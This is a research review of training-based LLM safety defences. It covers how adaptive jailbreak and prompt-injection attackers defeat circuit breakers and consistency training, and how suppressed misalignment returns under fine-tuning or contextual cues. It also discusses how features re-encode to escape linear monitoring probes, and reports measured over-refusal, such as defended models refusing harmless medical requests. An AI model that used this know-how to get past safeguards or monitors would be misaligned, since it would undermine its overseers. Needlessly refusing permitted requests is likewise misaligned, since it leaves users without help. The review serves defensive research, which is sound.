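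The GCG attack normally searches for text that makes the model begin its reply by agreeing to help. Circuit breakers can ruin the rest of the answer, so the attack may reach this target without obtaining anything harmful. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the target with one based on the meaning of the model's responses. Against Llama 3 with circuit breakers, the success rate rose from 2% to 23%, and it reached 50% in a further test on a subset of the requests. The defended model often began to stutter late in its answers, so some of the successes may have been less useful than complete answers.

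Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack each target. The attacker writes prompts, and its weights are updated using a score based on the target's responses. They tested this and other adaptive attacks on 12 defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The new success rates were above 90% for most of the defences. Against circuit breakers, the trained attacker succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests, and the researchers checked these successes by hand.

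Unlike the embedding attack, this one produces ordinary text, so it is directly relevant to hosted models. It shows that circuit breakers cannot stop every adversarial prompt. But Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker plenty of computing power and did not measure how much the attack needed. A defence that made attacks need ten times as much computing power would look the same in this test as one that did nothing, although the first would deter some attackers.

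Nasr and colleagues group circuit breakers with defences that train on a fixed set of examples. That approach failed in computer vision, where the only training that worked searched for new perturbations as the model learned. Latent adversarial training (LAT) searches in this way, so by this reasoning it might have done better than circuit breakers. Nasr and colleagues didn't test it, but the human red-teamers succeeded against it more often than against circuit breakers.

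Results also depend on how the tester counts successes. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight attacks on three open-weight models. Attacks in less widely used languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when a keyword search judged the answers, but only 2.7% of the time when a language model judged them with StrongREJECT's instructions. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two other attacks. In a separate experiment, the researchers sent each request 100 times without any disguise, and the success rate was 50% according to the language-model judge. A low success rate with one attempt per request is therefore weak evidence that a user who keeps trying will fail.

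### Consistency training on outputs or activations

The case for training activations also depends on whether doing so generalises better than training outputs. Consistency training allows a fairly direct comparison because it can train either one on the same examples. Each example pairs a plain request with a disguised version. The model usually refuses the plain harmful request, so its behaviour on that request can serve as the target for the disguised one.

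Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared the two versions. The output version trains the model to answer the disguised request with the text it wrote for the plain one. The activation version reduces

$$\sum_{l,t}\big\lVert h'_{l,t}(\text{disguised}) - h_{l,t}(\text{plain})\big\rVert^2$$

where $h$ is the original model's activation at layer $l$ and token $t$, and $h'$ is the activation of the model in training. The sum covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end. In jailbreaks, these may be only about six tokens, which mark the end of the user's message and the start of the reply.

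On Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two versions reduced sycophancy about equally, but the output version was better at preventing jailbreaks. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell repeated the comparison on five reasoning models in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026). They tested each defended model with a fixed set of jailbreaks and with an attacker trained against that model. The trained attacker had 40 attempts at each request, and the attack counted as successful if any attempt worked. Against undefended models, it succeeded on 88–100% of requests.

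| Model | Fixed jailbreaks, output training | Fixed jailbreaks, activation training | Trained attacker, output training | Trained attacker, activation training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 4.5% | 1% | 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.0% | 1.0% | 15% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.4% | 0.0% | 30% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51.0% | 2.4% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 14.3% | 11.2% | 57% | 33% |

Output training looked slightly better than activation training on two models under fixed jailbreaks, but this advantage disappeared on one and reversed on the other when the attacker could adapt. The reversal was clearer for prompt injection on GPT-OSS-20B. On one benchmark, fixed injections succeeded 27.6% of the time after output training and 39.3% after activation training. A trained attacker on the same benchmark succeeded 57.4% of the time after output training and 37.0% after activation training.

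Activation training did not stop prompt injection in general, although tests with only fixed injections would have suggested that it nearly did. On Qwen3-8B, it reduced the success rate of fixed injections on that benchmark to 0.7%, but the trained attacker still succeeded in 59.3% of cases. On Gemma, fixed injections succeeded in 2.0% of cases and the trained attacker in 96.3%.

The trained attackers were also weaker than they could have been. On Qwen3-1.7B with output training, the trained attacker succeeded on fewer requests than the fixed jailbreaks did, even though it had 40 attempts at each. A low attack success rate in the table may therefore reflect a weak attacker as well as a strong defence. Shah and colleagues also note that they didn't test attacks that use the model's gradients.

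The researchers' best evidence for activation training comes from an attack unlike those in the training data. They removed the reasoning that these models write before answering and inserted a passage from the undefended model that argued for complying. After activation training, all five models still refused at least 98% of the time, whereas most of the models with output training complied. This is probably because activation training acts on the tokens just before the reasoning starts, so the decision to refuse doesn't depend on the content of the reasoning.

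Output training can also improve without using activations. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, have the model write its own answer $y$ to the disguised request at every step. A frozen copy of the model, which sees the plain request, then scores each token:

$$\delta_t = \log P_{\text{trained}}(y_t \mid \text{disguised}) - \log P_{\text{frozen}}(y_t \mid \text{plain})$$

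Both probabilities also depend on the answer's earlier tokens. Suppose the model in training gives the word "Sure" a probability of 0.5, and the frozen copy gives it 0.01. Then $\delta_t$ is about 3.9, and training makes that word less likely. This corrects the model on the answers it currently writes, whereas ordinary output training keeps using answers collected at the start.

Averaged over three models, an attacker trained against each model succeeded on 97% of requests when the model had no defence, 5% after ordinary output training and close to 0% with the new method. On Qwen3-4B, the rates were 12% after ordinary output training and 0% with the new method. Ordinary output training can therefore defend well against an adaptive attacker, at least one of this strength.

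The two studies' figures aren't comparable, even though both trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B as the attacker. After ordinary output training, attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded 30% of the time in Shah and colleagues' test and 4% of the time in Han and colleagues'. Han and colleagues did not test activation training, and neither study tested circuit breakers or LAT against jailbreaks. Correcting the model's current answers may matter as much for generalisation as training its activations. Testing this would require training the same model with each of these defences and giving the attacker the same number of attempts against each.

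## Is the harmful computation removed or only suppressed?

A model that gives no harmful answers in a test may have lost the computation that produces them, or training may have only blocked that computation from reaching the output. If it is only blocked, an attacker or ordinary fine-tuning can restore the harmful answers just by undoing the block.

*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows how training can block a feature without removing the computation behind it in a very small network. Suppose a unit computes a score $s$ for some feature and outputs $\max(0, s + b)$. With $b = 0$, scores of 1 and 3 give outputs of 1 and 3. If training lowers $b$ to −5, both outputs become 0 and the feature seems to be gone, but the unit still computes $s$. In the experiments, restoring one such $b$ brought part of the feature back. This didn't work when training could also change the layers that compute the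 score. The paper doesn't claim that unlearning in large language models follows the same pattern.

In the strictest sense, an intervention has removed an ability from a model if restoring it takes as much training as teaching it to a similar model that never had it. If restoring it takes much less training, the intervention only suppressed it. There are many degrees in between, and a concept can be missing from one layer but present in the next.

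### Tests that can tell them apart

No single test settles the question, because each looks at a different part of the path from activations to behaviour.

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Relearning speed: fine-tune the model and see how fast the ability returns | Much faster recovery than in a model that never had the ability points to suppression | Slow recovery doesn't prove removal, since training may have become unstable or harder |
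| Re-injection: add the concept's direction to the activations at increasing strength | If a small dose brings the behaviour back, later layers still respond to the direction | Whether the model would produce the direction by itself |
| Refitted probe: train a new probe on the changed model | Success means the information is still in that layer | Whether the model uses the information, or whether a stronger probe would find it after a weak one fails |
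| Activation patching: replace one layer's activations with another model's | Which layers carry the behaviour | Which feature within those layers is responsible |
| Altered contexts: add cues from the training data to the test prompts | If a cue brings the behaviour back, the model still has it | That the behaviour is gone, since nobody can try every cue |

Relearning is most informative when the training data doesn't contain the answers. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes retraining a model on part of the material it was supposed to forget and testing it on the rest. If facts that were not in the new data also return, the model must have kept them. The paper traces such failures of unlearning to neurons that learn to suppress knowledge instead of erasing it. Retraining on unrelated, harmless data is an even stricter test, and in the retests of RepNoise and TAR it restored much of what the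 defences had suppressed.

*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to test whether a model's internal representations can be restored after unlearning. For most methods that unlearn without retraining from scratch, the information they were meant to remove was still recoverable in the middle layers, even when unlearning appeared successful from the model's outputs.

### Misalignment returns under BLOCK-EM

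BLOCK-EM adds a penalty during fine-tuning when 20 chosen SAE latents at layer 20 strengthen, and it greatly reduced emergent misalignment during one pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept training with the penalty in place, misalignment gradually returned, even at high penalty weights. At $\lambda = 3{,}000$, about 32% of answers to new general questions were misaligned after two passes. The measured penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the 20 latents had not become active again, and the model must have been producing the behaviour in some other way.

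Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations:

- **Feature drift.** Fine-tuning changed what the latents mean, so the penalty no longer acts on the features that cause misalignment.
- **Other directions.** The 20 latents cover only some of the directions at layer 20 that can cause misalignment, and the layers up to that point learned to use the rest.
- **Later layers.** The penalty can only influence layers 1 to 20. Layers 21 to 32 train on the bad advice without restriction, so they may have learned to misbehave by themselves.

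Misalignment still returned when the long training was repeated with the later layers (21 to 32) frozen, so its return doesn't depend on changes in those layers.

Activation patching also suggests that the returning misalignment originates at or before the blocked layer. As the misaligned model wrote each new token, the researchers replaced its activation at layer 20 with the one the original model computed for the same text. No answers were misaligned or incoherent, and 2% were refusals, even though the later layers kept their fine-tuned weights. In a separate test, they patched only the prompt tokens, one layer at a time. Patching a layer before layer 20 reduced misalignment more than patching layer 20 or a later layer.

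Patching doesn't distinguish feature drift from a harmful signal carried in other directions, because replacing the whole activation would remove the signal in either case. The SAE still reconstructed layer 20's activations accurately, but this is weak evidence against drift because some latents could have changed their role while the overall reconstruction stayed accurate.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu found more direct evidence that layer 20 still had other directions capable of changing the behaviour. They repeated their search on the model whose misalignment had returned and found 20 new latents at that layer. They scored each latent by adding how much misalignment it caused in the original model to how much it removed from a misaligned one. The new latents averaged 14 percentage points, compared with 24 for the old ones.

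The researchers then repeated the long training with a penalty on 100 latents, drawn from both searches, and misalignment stayed consistently lower. Their other experiments found that penalizing larger sets generally suppresses more misalignment, whichever model the latents come from. The result therefore shows that penalizing more latents helps, but not that the model had switched to these particular latents.

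A short list of features is likely to miss some of the possible routes. In single-pass training, the penalty became much more effective once it covered about 13 latents. The three latents added to the initial 10 had little effect alone, so the improvement came from covering enough latents together.

### Why a fixed constraint invites re-encoding

Fel and colleagues use a two-layer linear model to explain why training finds another direction. The encoder turns an input $x$ into an activation $z = Wx$. A fixed projection $P$ deletes the direction that represents an unwanted feature $u$, and the output layer computes $\hat y = w^{\top}Pz$. Let $W_u$ be the column of $W$ that encodes $u$, $\delta$ the prediction error and $\eta$ the learning rate. One training step changes that column by

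$$\Delta W_u = -\eta\,(Pw)\,\mathbb{E}[\delta\,u]$$

The last factor measures how strongly the error depends on $u$. If $u$ helps to predict the answer, deleting $u$ creates an error that depends on $u$, and training starts to restore it. The factor $Pw$ is the part of the output layer's direction that remains after the projection, so the new encoding appears where the output layer can read it.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, a wanted feature $c$ and an unwanted feature $u$, which are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The correct answer is $c + u$, and the output layer adds the two numbers, so $w = (1, 1)$. Applying the projection $P$ removes the second number and leaves a prediction of $c$, with error $\delta = -u$. Then $\mathbb{E}[\delta u] = -1$ and $Pw = (1, 0)$. With a learning rate of 0.1, $W_u$, the weights that write $u$ into the activation, changes by $(0.1,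 0)$, and the activation becomes $(c + 0.1u,\; u)$. The projection still removes the second number, but the first now includes $0.1u$. Further steps increase that share until the model again predicts from both features.

The same thing happens in a deeper network with a residual stream, where all the layers before the projection receive a training signal to rebuild the feature. This fits the finding that misalignment returns under BLOCK-EM from layers at or before the 20th. The analysis covers a projection, which Fel and colleagues treat as the limit of a very strong penalty, and does not address how long re-encoding takes in a large model.

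In the example, periodically finding the unwanted feature $u$ again and deleting its new direction would also damage the wanted feature, because $u$ now shares a direction with $c$. Fel and colleagues observed this in a small residual network. When they updated the projection every 20 steps or less often, a linear probe could recover $u$ well between updates. Deleting it again then cut the network's accuracy to about 50%, although the network could have reached 65% using only the wanted features.

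When the projection was updated every 10 steps or more often, however, a linear probe found almost nothing, yet accuracy after a fresh deletion stayed at 80%, close to the best possible with both features. A nonlinear probe recovered $u$ almost perfectly. The network had learned to store something close to the product of the two features.

A linear probe can miss a feature that is stored as part of a product. Suppose $u$ and $c$ are each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the activation contains $c$ and $uc$. Both numbers average zero whether $u$ is +1 or −1, so no weighted sum of them correlates with $u$. A later layer that can multiply them still recovers $u$, because $uc \times c = u$.

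In one run of a toy network, Fel and colleagues removed the nonlinear block after the projection. Accuracy fell to 50%, although a nonlinear probe could still find most of the information about $u$. Information can therefore remain in a layer even when no later layer can use it.

### Three outcomes for a penalised concept

In their classifier of waterbirds and landbirds, Fel and colleagues found three reasons why the background could stop being readable along the original direction. With some penalties, it stayed readable along that direction. They don't claim that these three reasons cover every way around a constraint.

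When the penalty stayed on its original direction, the classifier stopped relying on that direction, but the encoder began to represent the background along another one. Recomputing the direction every 50 training steps tracked these changes and raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from about 85% to 95%. A similar but milder change occurred in the sycophancy experiment, where the original direction became slightly worse at detecting sycophancy but a newly trained linear probe still detected it perfectly.

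Training can also remove information about the background from a layer. When training used the gradient-times-input penalty and regularly updated the direction, the average activations for land and water backgrounds merged within each type of bird. Even a newly trained nonlinear probe could not tell the backgrounds apart at the last layer. Training can satisfy this penalty by removing the concept from the activation, as in the example of gender and résumés.

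Finally, the background can remain in a nonlinear form. The researchers applied LEACE at layer 9, which makes the average activation the same with and without a concept. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the original linear probe then scored 0.44 and a new linear probe 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. The averages matched, but the variation around them still depended on the background. Within two layers, the network had converted this information back into a form that linear probes could read.

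A probe can therefore fail for several reasons. Fel and colleagues define five levels of monitoring, each keeping less of the original probe than the one before. The last column gives the most likely explanation if no earlier level works.

| Level | What reads the concept | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original linear probe | The concept is still readable in the old way |
| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer | It moved to another direction |
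| 3 | A new nonlinear probe at the same layer | It survives in a nonlinear form |
| 4 | A new probe at another layer | This layer lost it, but the model didn't |
| 5 | A separate model that reads the input or output | This says nothing about what the trained model represents |

Only a failure to find a concept at levels 1 to 4 would suggest that it has been removed from the model, and even then a better probe might find it. These changes also affect developers who use probes to monitor a model, whether or not the unwanted behaviour survives.

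### Editing a finished model

Nadaf's experiments suggest that deleting the cause of a model's bad behaviour after normal training, which many developers would prefer, is harder than preventing the behaviour during training. Projecting the persona subspace out of a misaligned model at three layers as it ran removed 36% of the misalignment, with a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 52%. Removing a random subspace had no such effect. The remaining misalignment may arise through other routes, or the projection may be too weak, and the experiment doesn't show which.

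Nadaf also tried to make the change permanent by editing weights. One edit subtracted the persona component from the weight changes of three published misaligned models. It didn't selectively reduce misalignment, which isn't surprising because that component made up only 0.3% of the change. A second edit deleted a direction meant to capture a general tendency to be misaligned, but not the ability to portray a bad character. If anything, the edit weakened that ability more than the tendency, though chance could explain the difference.

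In the most informative edit, Nadaf took the original model, with no harmful fine-tuning, and deleted the persona subspace from the output of six weight matrices in layers 18, 24 and 30. Nadaf then re-injected the persona direction into the activations at increasing strength and measured how much more probable fixed misaligned answers became relative to aligned ones at each strength, over 75 prompts.

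In both the edited and the unedited model, the shift passed Nadaf's threshold at a dose of 0.15, which means adding a vector 15% as long as a typical activation. If the edit had removed the persona, the edited model should have needed a larger dose. The edited model also responded 1.21 times as strongly as the unedited one to increases in the dose. A random direction never reached the threshold.

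This part of the test adds the direction after the edited matrices, so it checks whether later layers still respond to the persona. An edit that stopped the model from producing the direction but left those layers unchanged would also fail, so failure is weaker evidence against an edit than it may seem.

Nadaf's follow-up addresses that objection. When Nadaf searched for the persona direction in the edited model, about 97% of it lay inside the subspace that the edit was supposed to clear. Nadaf describes the direction as having re-formed, but the model was not trained after the edit, so it had not relearned anything. The other 45 layers also write to the residual stream and probably still supply the direction.

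The experiment's main limits are that the edited model had never been misaligned and that Nadaf measured the probability of fixed answers instead of letting the model write its own. It therefore shows that this edit left the persona in place, but doesn't rule out that another edit could remove it. All three edits relied on directions found in activations, but Nadaf reports that the weight changes from harmful fine-tuning are concentrated in a different set of directions. Nobody has yet tried to delete those directions from a finished model.

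Nadaf also tested whether a prompt that made bad behaviour seem expected would restore the misalignment in the edited model. Nadaf reports in the main text that the shift passed the threshold, but in an appendix that it did not, so the result is inconclusive.

### When cues bring the behaviour back

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) provide much clearer evidence about prompts in *Conditional misalignment*. They tested models that seemed well behaved on the standard questions for emergent misalignment by adding cues from the training data to those questions.

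In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and included a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But when the researchers changed "road trip" to "fishing trip" in the prompt "I feel bored on a road trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. When they asked how to make money quickly in the maritime industry, 4.3% were. The misaligned answers went beyond poisonous recipes, so the model had learned a broader tendency toward misaligned answers that depended on the topic.

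The effect was stronger with insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked it the standard questions with or without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. Without the instruction, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the training data. With it, 22.3% were misaligned when insecure code made up only 20%. A developer who tested only without the instruction would have concluded that mixing in harmless data had solved the problem.

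Training on harmless data afterwards worked better. GPT-4o was fine-tuned on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. With the Python instruction, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. The later training made misaligned answers rare even with the instruction, but it did not completely remove the tendency to give them.

Presenting the insecure code as teaching material had seemed to prevent most of the broad misalignment, but here too some of it appeared when prompts resembled the training context. When Dubiński and colleagues wrapped each question in a request about preparing a class, GPT-4.1 models trained on this material gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time on average. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%, so the effect depends on the model.

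Inoculation prompts can become triggers too. GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Without that instruction, the training appeared to have done little harm. But when given apparently harmless instructions, such as to be truth-seeking, the trained model gave misaligned answers that the original model didn't.

Training a model on answers it had written itself reduced conditional misalignment in GPT-4.1 but not in Qwen3-32B. In an experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 was given its inoculation prompt again after training. It gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had written the training data itself, and 21.6% if another model had. With self-written data, prompts similar or opposite to the inoculation prompt no longer caused any misaligned answers. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced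 conditional misalignment but did not eliminate it.

A model trained on a mixture may learn from the start to behave badly only in certain contexts, so these results don't always mean that a general tendency formed and was then suppressed. In either case, a user who happens to supply the cue will get the bad behavior.

Dubiński and colleagues changed the training data and prompts, not the activations, so it remains unclear whether harmful behavior would return under similar conditions after concept ablation or BLOCK-EM. BLOCK-EM is a good candidate for testing this because models trained with it still give the bad financial advice they were trained on. Researchers could ask these models BLOCK-EM's usual general questions in a financial setting, particularly after longer training.

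### The case for real removal

The strongest evidence that training can remove a concept from a layer comes from the bird classifier trained with the gradient-times-input penalty. A newly trained nonlinear probe could not detect the photograph's background at the last layer, even though the probe was more powerful than the part of the classifier that produces the answer. Fel and colleagues reason that the classifier therefore has no background information left to use. The argument is weaker at earlier layers, where later processing could recover information that a probe misses. The result also may not extend to a tendency to give harmful advice, which is much more complex than a photograph's background.

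Nadaf's projection during training gives the best result for misalignment. After a second pass through the bad advice, 0.024% of answers were misaligned from the model trained with the projection, compared with 25.3% from the model trained without it. Nadaf switched the projection off before testing, so it was not suppressing the behaviour during the tests. By contrast, misalignment returned under BLOCK-EM, and the two-layer model predicts that training will re-encode what is removed. Deleting a whole subspace at three layers may leave training fewer ways to produce misalignment than penalising 20 latents at one layer. Two passes may also be too few for another way to develop.

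The projection prevented the model from learning a behaviour, which is different from removing one it already had. It is also unclear exactly what the projection prevented, because the narrow behaviour was lost. The persona subspace came from the original model, and the experiment doesn't show that the projection removed it from the weights.

For hazardous knowledge, acting during pretraining has worked better than unlearning afterwards. The simplest way is to filter the data. *DETER* (2026) goes further by suppressing a subject while the model learns everything else. It then measures how much biomedical text from PubMed a model must be trained on before it predicts such text as well as an unfiltered model. At every model size, models that had the subject suppressed during pretraining needed more than twice as much text as those treated with either filtering alone or the unlearning method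 RMU.

A model trained on filtered data has had little chance to learn the subject. If the suppressed model learns it even more slowly, missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation, and pretraining must also have made the subject harder to learn. This helps against an attacker with a limited budget, but it also means that slow relearning alone doesn't prove that the knowledge is absent.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) presents REX, a method that removes hazardous knowledge by deleting part of the network. REX trains the router of a mixture-of-experts model to send text on hazardous subjects to a particular group of experts, which the developer deletes before delivering the model. If a customer wants fine-tuning, the developer puts those experts back, trains the complete model on the customer's data and deletes the experts again, so that any hazardous knowledge learned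 from the data is removed with them.

REX kept most of its effect after ordinary fine-tuning, while the unlearning methods it was compared with lost most of theirs. This advantage depends on the provider controlling the fine-tuning, because someone who downloads the delivered, cut-down model can fine-tune it directly, without first restoring the experts. When fine-tuned this way, the model scored 9.6 to 20.2 percentage points higher on hazardous biology questions than it did with the full procedure.

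## What do these methods cost in ability and in refusals of harmless requests?

Training that disrupts harmful computation can also disrupt computation the model needs for ordinary work. The model may lose ability, refuse harmless requests or answer them with broken text, and the training takes computing power. A defence can do well on one of these four problems and badly on another, so developers need to measure each one.

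### The developers' own figures

Developers usually measure ability with standard tests such as MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and MT-Bench, which tests conversation. To measure over-refusal, they send the model harmless requests and count the refusals, often by searching for stock phrases. The requests may come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, or from XSTest, whose harmless requests contain alarming words. High perplexity, which means that a language model assigns the text a low probability, can reveal broken output. Developers measure training compute by the number of passes through the model or the time on a graphics processor.

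The table gives figures before and after each defence. For Vaccine, both figures were measured after a customer's fine-tuning, and the first is for a model with ordinary alignment. A dash means the main results include no such figure.

| Method and model | Ability | Harmless requests refused | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers, Llama-3-8B | MT-Bench: 8.05 → 8.00 | 2.2% → 6.2% | 20 minutes on one processor |
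| Circuit breakers, Mistral-7B | MT-Bench: 7.60 → 7.53 | 2.0% → 3.4% | 20 minutes on one processor |
| Latent adversarial training (LAT), Llama-3-8B | MMLU: 63.8% → 61.3% | 0.0% → 0.2% | 9 times refusal training |
| Representation noising, Llama-2-7B | MMLU: 46% → 45% | No clear change | — |
| Vaccine, Llama-2-7B | School mathematics: 23.4% → 22.4% | — | Twice the time per step |

These methods reduce ability only slightly. For circuit breakers, Zou and colleagues also report average accuracy over six tests of knowledge and reasoning. The average fell from 68.8% to 68.3% on Llama and stayed at 65.4% on Mistral, although Mistral's scores on individual tests changed. Its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 82.6% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, and rose from 42.9% to 44.1% on school mathematics. Llama with circuit breakers scored slightly higher than the original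 model on a test of calling functions correctly (76.0% against 74.8%).

LAT lowered Llama-3's MMLU score by 2.5 points. Ordinary refusal training left the score at 63.9%, so the perturbations probably caused the drop. They don't seem to have caused over-refusal. On Llama-2-7B, the original model refused 2.4% of harmless requests, the one with refusal training 6.4%, and the one with embedding and latent perturbations 3.8%, although these differences are within the variation between runs. Sheshadri and colleagues had GPT-4 write the harmless requests in the style of their harmful ones, then searched the replies for refusal phrases, a method that counts broken text as a normal answer.

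Rosati and colleagues ran five ability tests after representation noising, and the largest drop was two points. The tamper-resistance method TAR lowered general-knowledge scores by much more, about 11 points. Huang and colleagues found that Vaccine's effect depended on the customer's task. Scores fell by 1.8 points for labelling film reviews, did not fall for sorting news articles, and rose by about one point for following general instructions.

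None of these methods slows the model down once it is in use, and the training takes little compute. Each LAT run finished within 12 hours on a single processor. With representation noising, much of the effort goes into preparing the paired harmful and safe answers.

### Why harmless requests trigger circuit breakers

The largest drawback in the table is the rise in refusals of harmless requests with circuit breakers. Rerouting changes the model's weights, so it affects every text whose activations resemble those of the harmful examples, even if the text is harmless.

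As a simplified example, suppose each activation has only two numbers, and training changes the activation of a harmful text from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The change in the weights adds the first number to the second, then sets the first to zero. A question about a drug's effects on the body might have the activation (0.8, 0.6) because it shares a subject with the harmful text, so its activation becomes (0, 1.4). A gardening question with the activation (0, 1) is unchanged.

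The retain set counters this only for the kinds of text it contains. If it contains only gardening questions, the retain loss in this example is zero and doesn't penalize changes to the drug question's activation. If it includes the drug question, the shift from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 1.4) adds a loss of about 1.13. Training then has to separate the drug question from the harmful text by some other difference. Real activations have thousands of numbers, which leaves room for such a difference.

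Zou and colleagues put XSTest in the retain set for this reason. They apply the rerouting loss to both the user's request and the reply, so a request that merely sounds harmful may disrupt the model's activations before it begins its reply.

Leaving correct refusals out of Llama-3's retain set made the model more resistant to attack but less capable. Zou and colleagues did not report how often this version refused harmless requests, so some of the apparent gain in safety could be because the model got worse at answering any request.

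### Independent tests

A few days after the release of the Llama-3 model with circuit breakers, Confirm Labs tested it on harmless requests from OR-Bench (*Breaking Circuit Breakers*, 2024). It refused 38.5% of them, compared with 4% for the original model. OR-Bench's developers had language models rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones that still look suspicious, then filtered the results. *OR-Bench* (2024) reports that the original Llama-3-8B refused 6.8% of the full set of 80,000 requests, so the 4% figure is plausible. Lu and colleagues had found a similar rise in refusals with circuit breakers they trained themselves.

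Some of the refusals seem to be reactions to single words. In the LessWrong discussion of *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a tester described asking the defended model for help getting Covid treatment "without breaking the law". The model refused, although the user said they could barely breathe. It also refused to respond to a remark about a neighbour who dealt drugs and liked guns, whereas the original model offered sympathy.

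Another participant objected that word-matching can't be the whole explanation. The defended model correctly refused a question about putting one's boss "to sleep forever", which contains no obviously dangerous word, and it also recognised harmful requests in French. The model may recognise harmful meaning quite well but still give some words too much weight.

XSTest, the other common test, can't fairly measure over-refusal in the released circuit-breaker models because they were trained on it. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, therefore retrained circuit breakers with XSTest removed from the retain set. The Llama version still balanced safety and helpfulness fairly well, but the Mistral version had a high refusal rate because it answered many harmless requests with gibberish. Mistral's retain set contained no added refusals, so removing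 XSTest left only ordinary conversations. Kim and colleagues were comparing circuit breakers with their own method, but removing test questions from the training data is a sound correction.

LAT seems to have no comparable independent test of over-refusal. Its figures come from requests that its developers designed, and the results for circuit breakers show how much the choice of requests matters. Training a Qwen model with RepBend and training Mistral with rewards from a frozen copy also caused far more over-refusal than the circuit-breaker developers' table shows for their method.

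### Why the figures disagree

Confirm Labs' tester repeated the WildChat test on 200 requests and got results similar to those of Zou and colleagues. The difference between 6.2% and 38.5% is therefore mostly due to the kind of requests in each test. OR-Bench consists almost entirely of requests that sound suspicious, which are rare in everyday use.

Suppose 5% of everyday requests sound suspicious, and a model refuses 4% of those and 2% of the rest. It then refuses 2.1% overall. If a defence raises the first rate to 40% and leaves the second unchanged, the overall rate rises only to 3.9%, even though refusals of suspicious-sounding requests are ten times as common. The overall rate matters most for a general assistant. A nurse or a security researcher, whose ordinary questions often sound dangerous, would see a refusal rate closer to the OR-Bench figure.

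Which model refuses more can depend on the requests used to test them. On WildChat, Claude 3 Opus refused 20.6% of requests, more than three times as many as Llama-3 with circuit breakers. But on the OR-Bench sample, the circuit-breaker model refused far more than Opus and the other models tested.

Scoring also differs between the original and circuit-breaker models. Zou and colleagues searched both sets of replies for refusal phrases, but for the circuit-breaker models they also counted replies with unusual perplexity, since those models may produce nonsense instead of a refusal. This is a sensible way to catch broken text, but it combines refusals and nonsense in one figure. The difference matters to users, who can understand a refusal and rephrase the request but get no useful information from nonsense.

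People also disagree about which refusals are mistakes. One participant in the LessWrong discussion thought it acceptable to refuse a request for help installing Python "without unauthorized access". The tester replied that making a model more cautious is the easiest way to reduce attack success, so a defence's gains look smaller if it also refuses more harmless requests than before. To compare defences fairly, researchers would adjust each one until all of them refuse the same share of harmless requests, then measure how often attacks succeed. Zou and colleagues did this when they compared circuit breakers with probes, but they matched the refusal rates on WildChat, where over-refusal is hardest to see.

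A refusal rate is a crude measure even when the test requests are good. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) argue in *RefusalBench* that it ranks leading models incorrectly on biological research prompts.

### Side effects of defences outside the model

A wider comparison shows that ability benchmarks can easily miss over-refusal. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the side effects of 11 jailbreak defences on six open models. All 11 work while the model runs, by filtering or rewriting prompts, adding instructions or checking answers. None trains the model's representations, so the results are not direct evidence about circuit breakers or LAT.

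The clearest example is a filter that rejects prompts with unusual perplexity. On Llama-3.1-8B, it left accuracy on school mathematics at 81%, but full refusals of ordinary requests rose from 1.6% to 42.9%. The share of unsafe requests that the model accepted fell only from 7.5% to 7.0%. These unsafe requests were a poor test of protection, because the filter is meant to catch the strange strings that attacks like GCG add. Zhang and colleagues still recommend such filters as a default for general-purpose assistants because they preserve ability and need little compute, but the rise in refusals they measured is a strong argument against that advice.

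Self-Defend, which examines a request before the model answers it, reduced Mistral-7B's acceptance of unsafe requests from 28% to 1%. But it also raised full refusals of harmless XSTest requests from 0.4% to 80.8% and cut accuracy on school mathematics from 55% to 1%.

Some losses in ability appeared only in particular subjects. When LlamaGuard, a separate safety model, checked Llama's answers, accuracy fell from 53% to 15% on health questions and from 31% to 9% on law questions, but stayed at 48% on harder mathematics questions.

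Defences that work outside the model can also add computation to every answer. SmoothLLM, which runs several altered copies of each prompt, increased delay and energy use on Llama by more than 400%. Training-time methods avoid this extra computation, which is an advantage for a provider that serves many users.

### Reducing over-refusal

The most direct remedy for extra refusals is to train the model on the boundary between harmful and harmless requests, as X-Boundary does by adding a loss on activations. In Lu and colleagues' test, this loss removed the extra refusals without weakening the defence.

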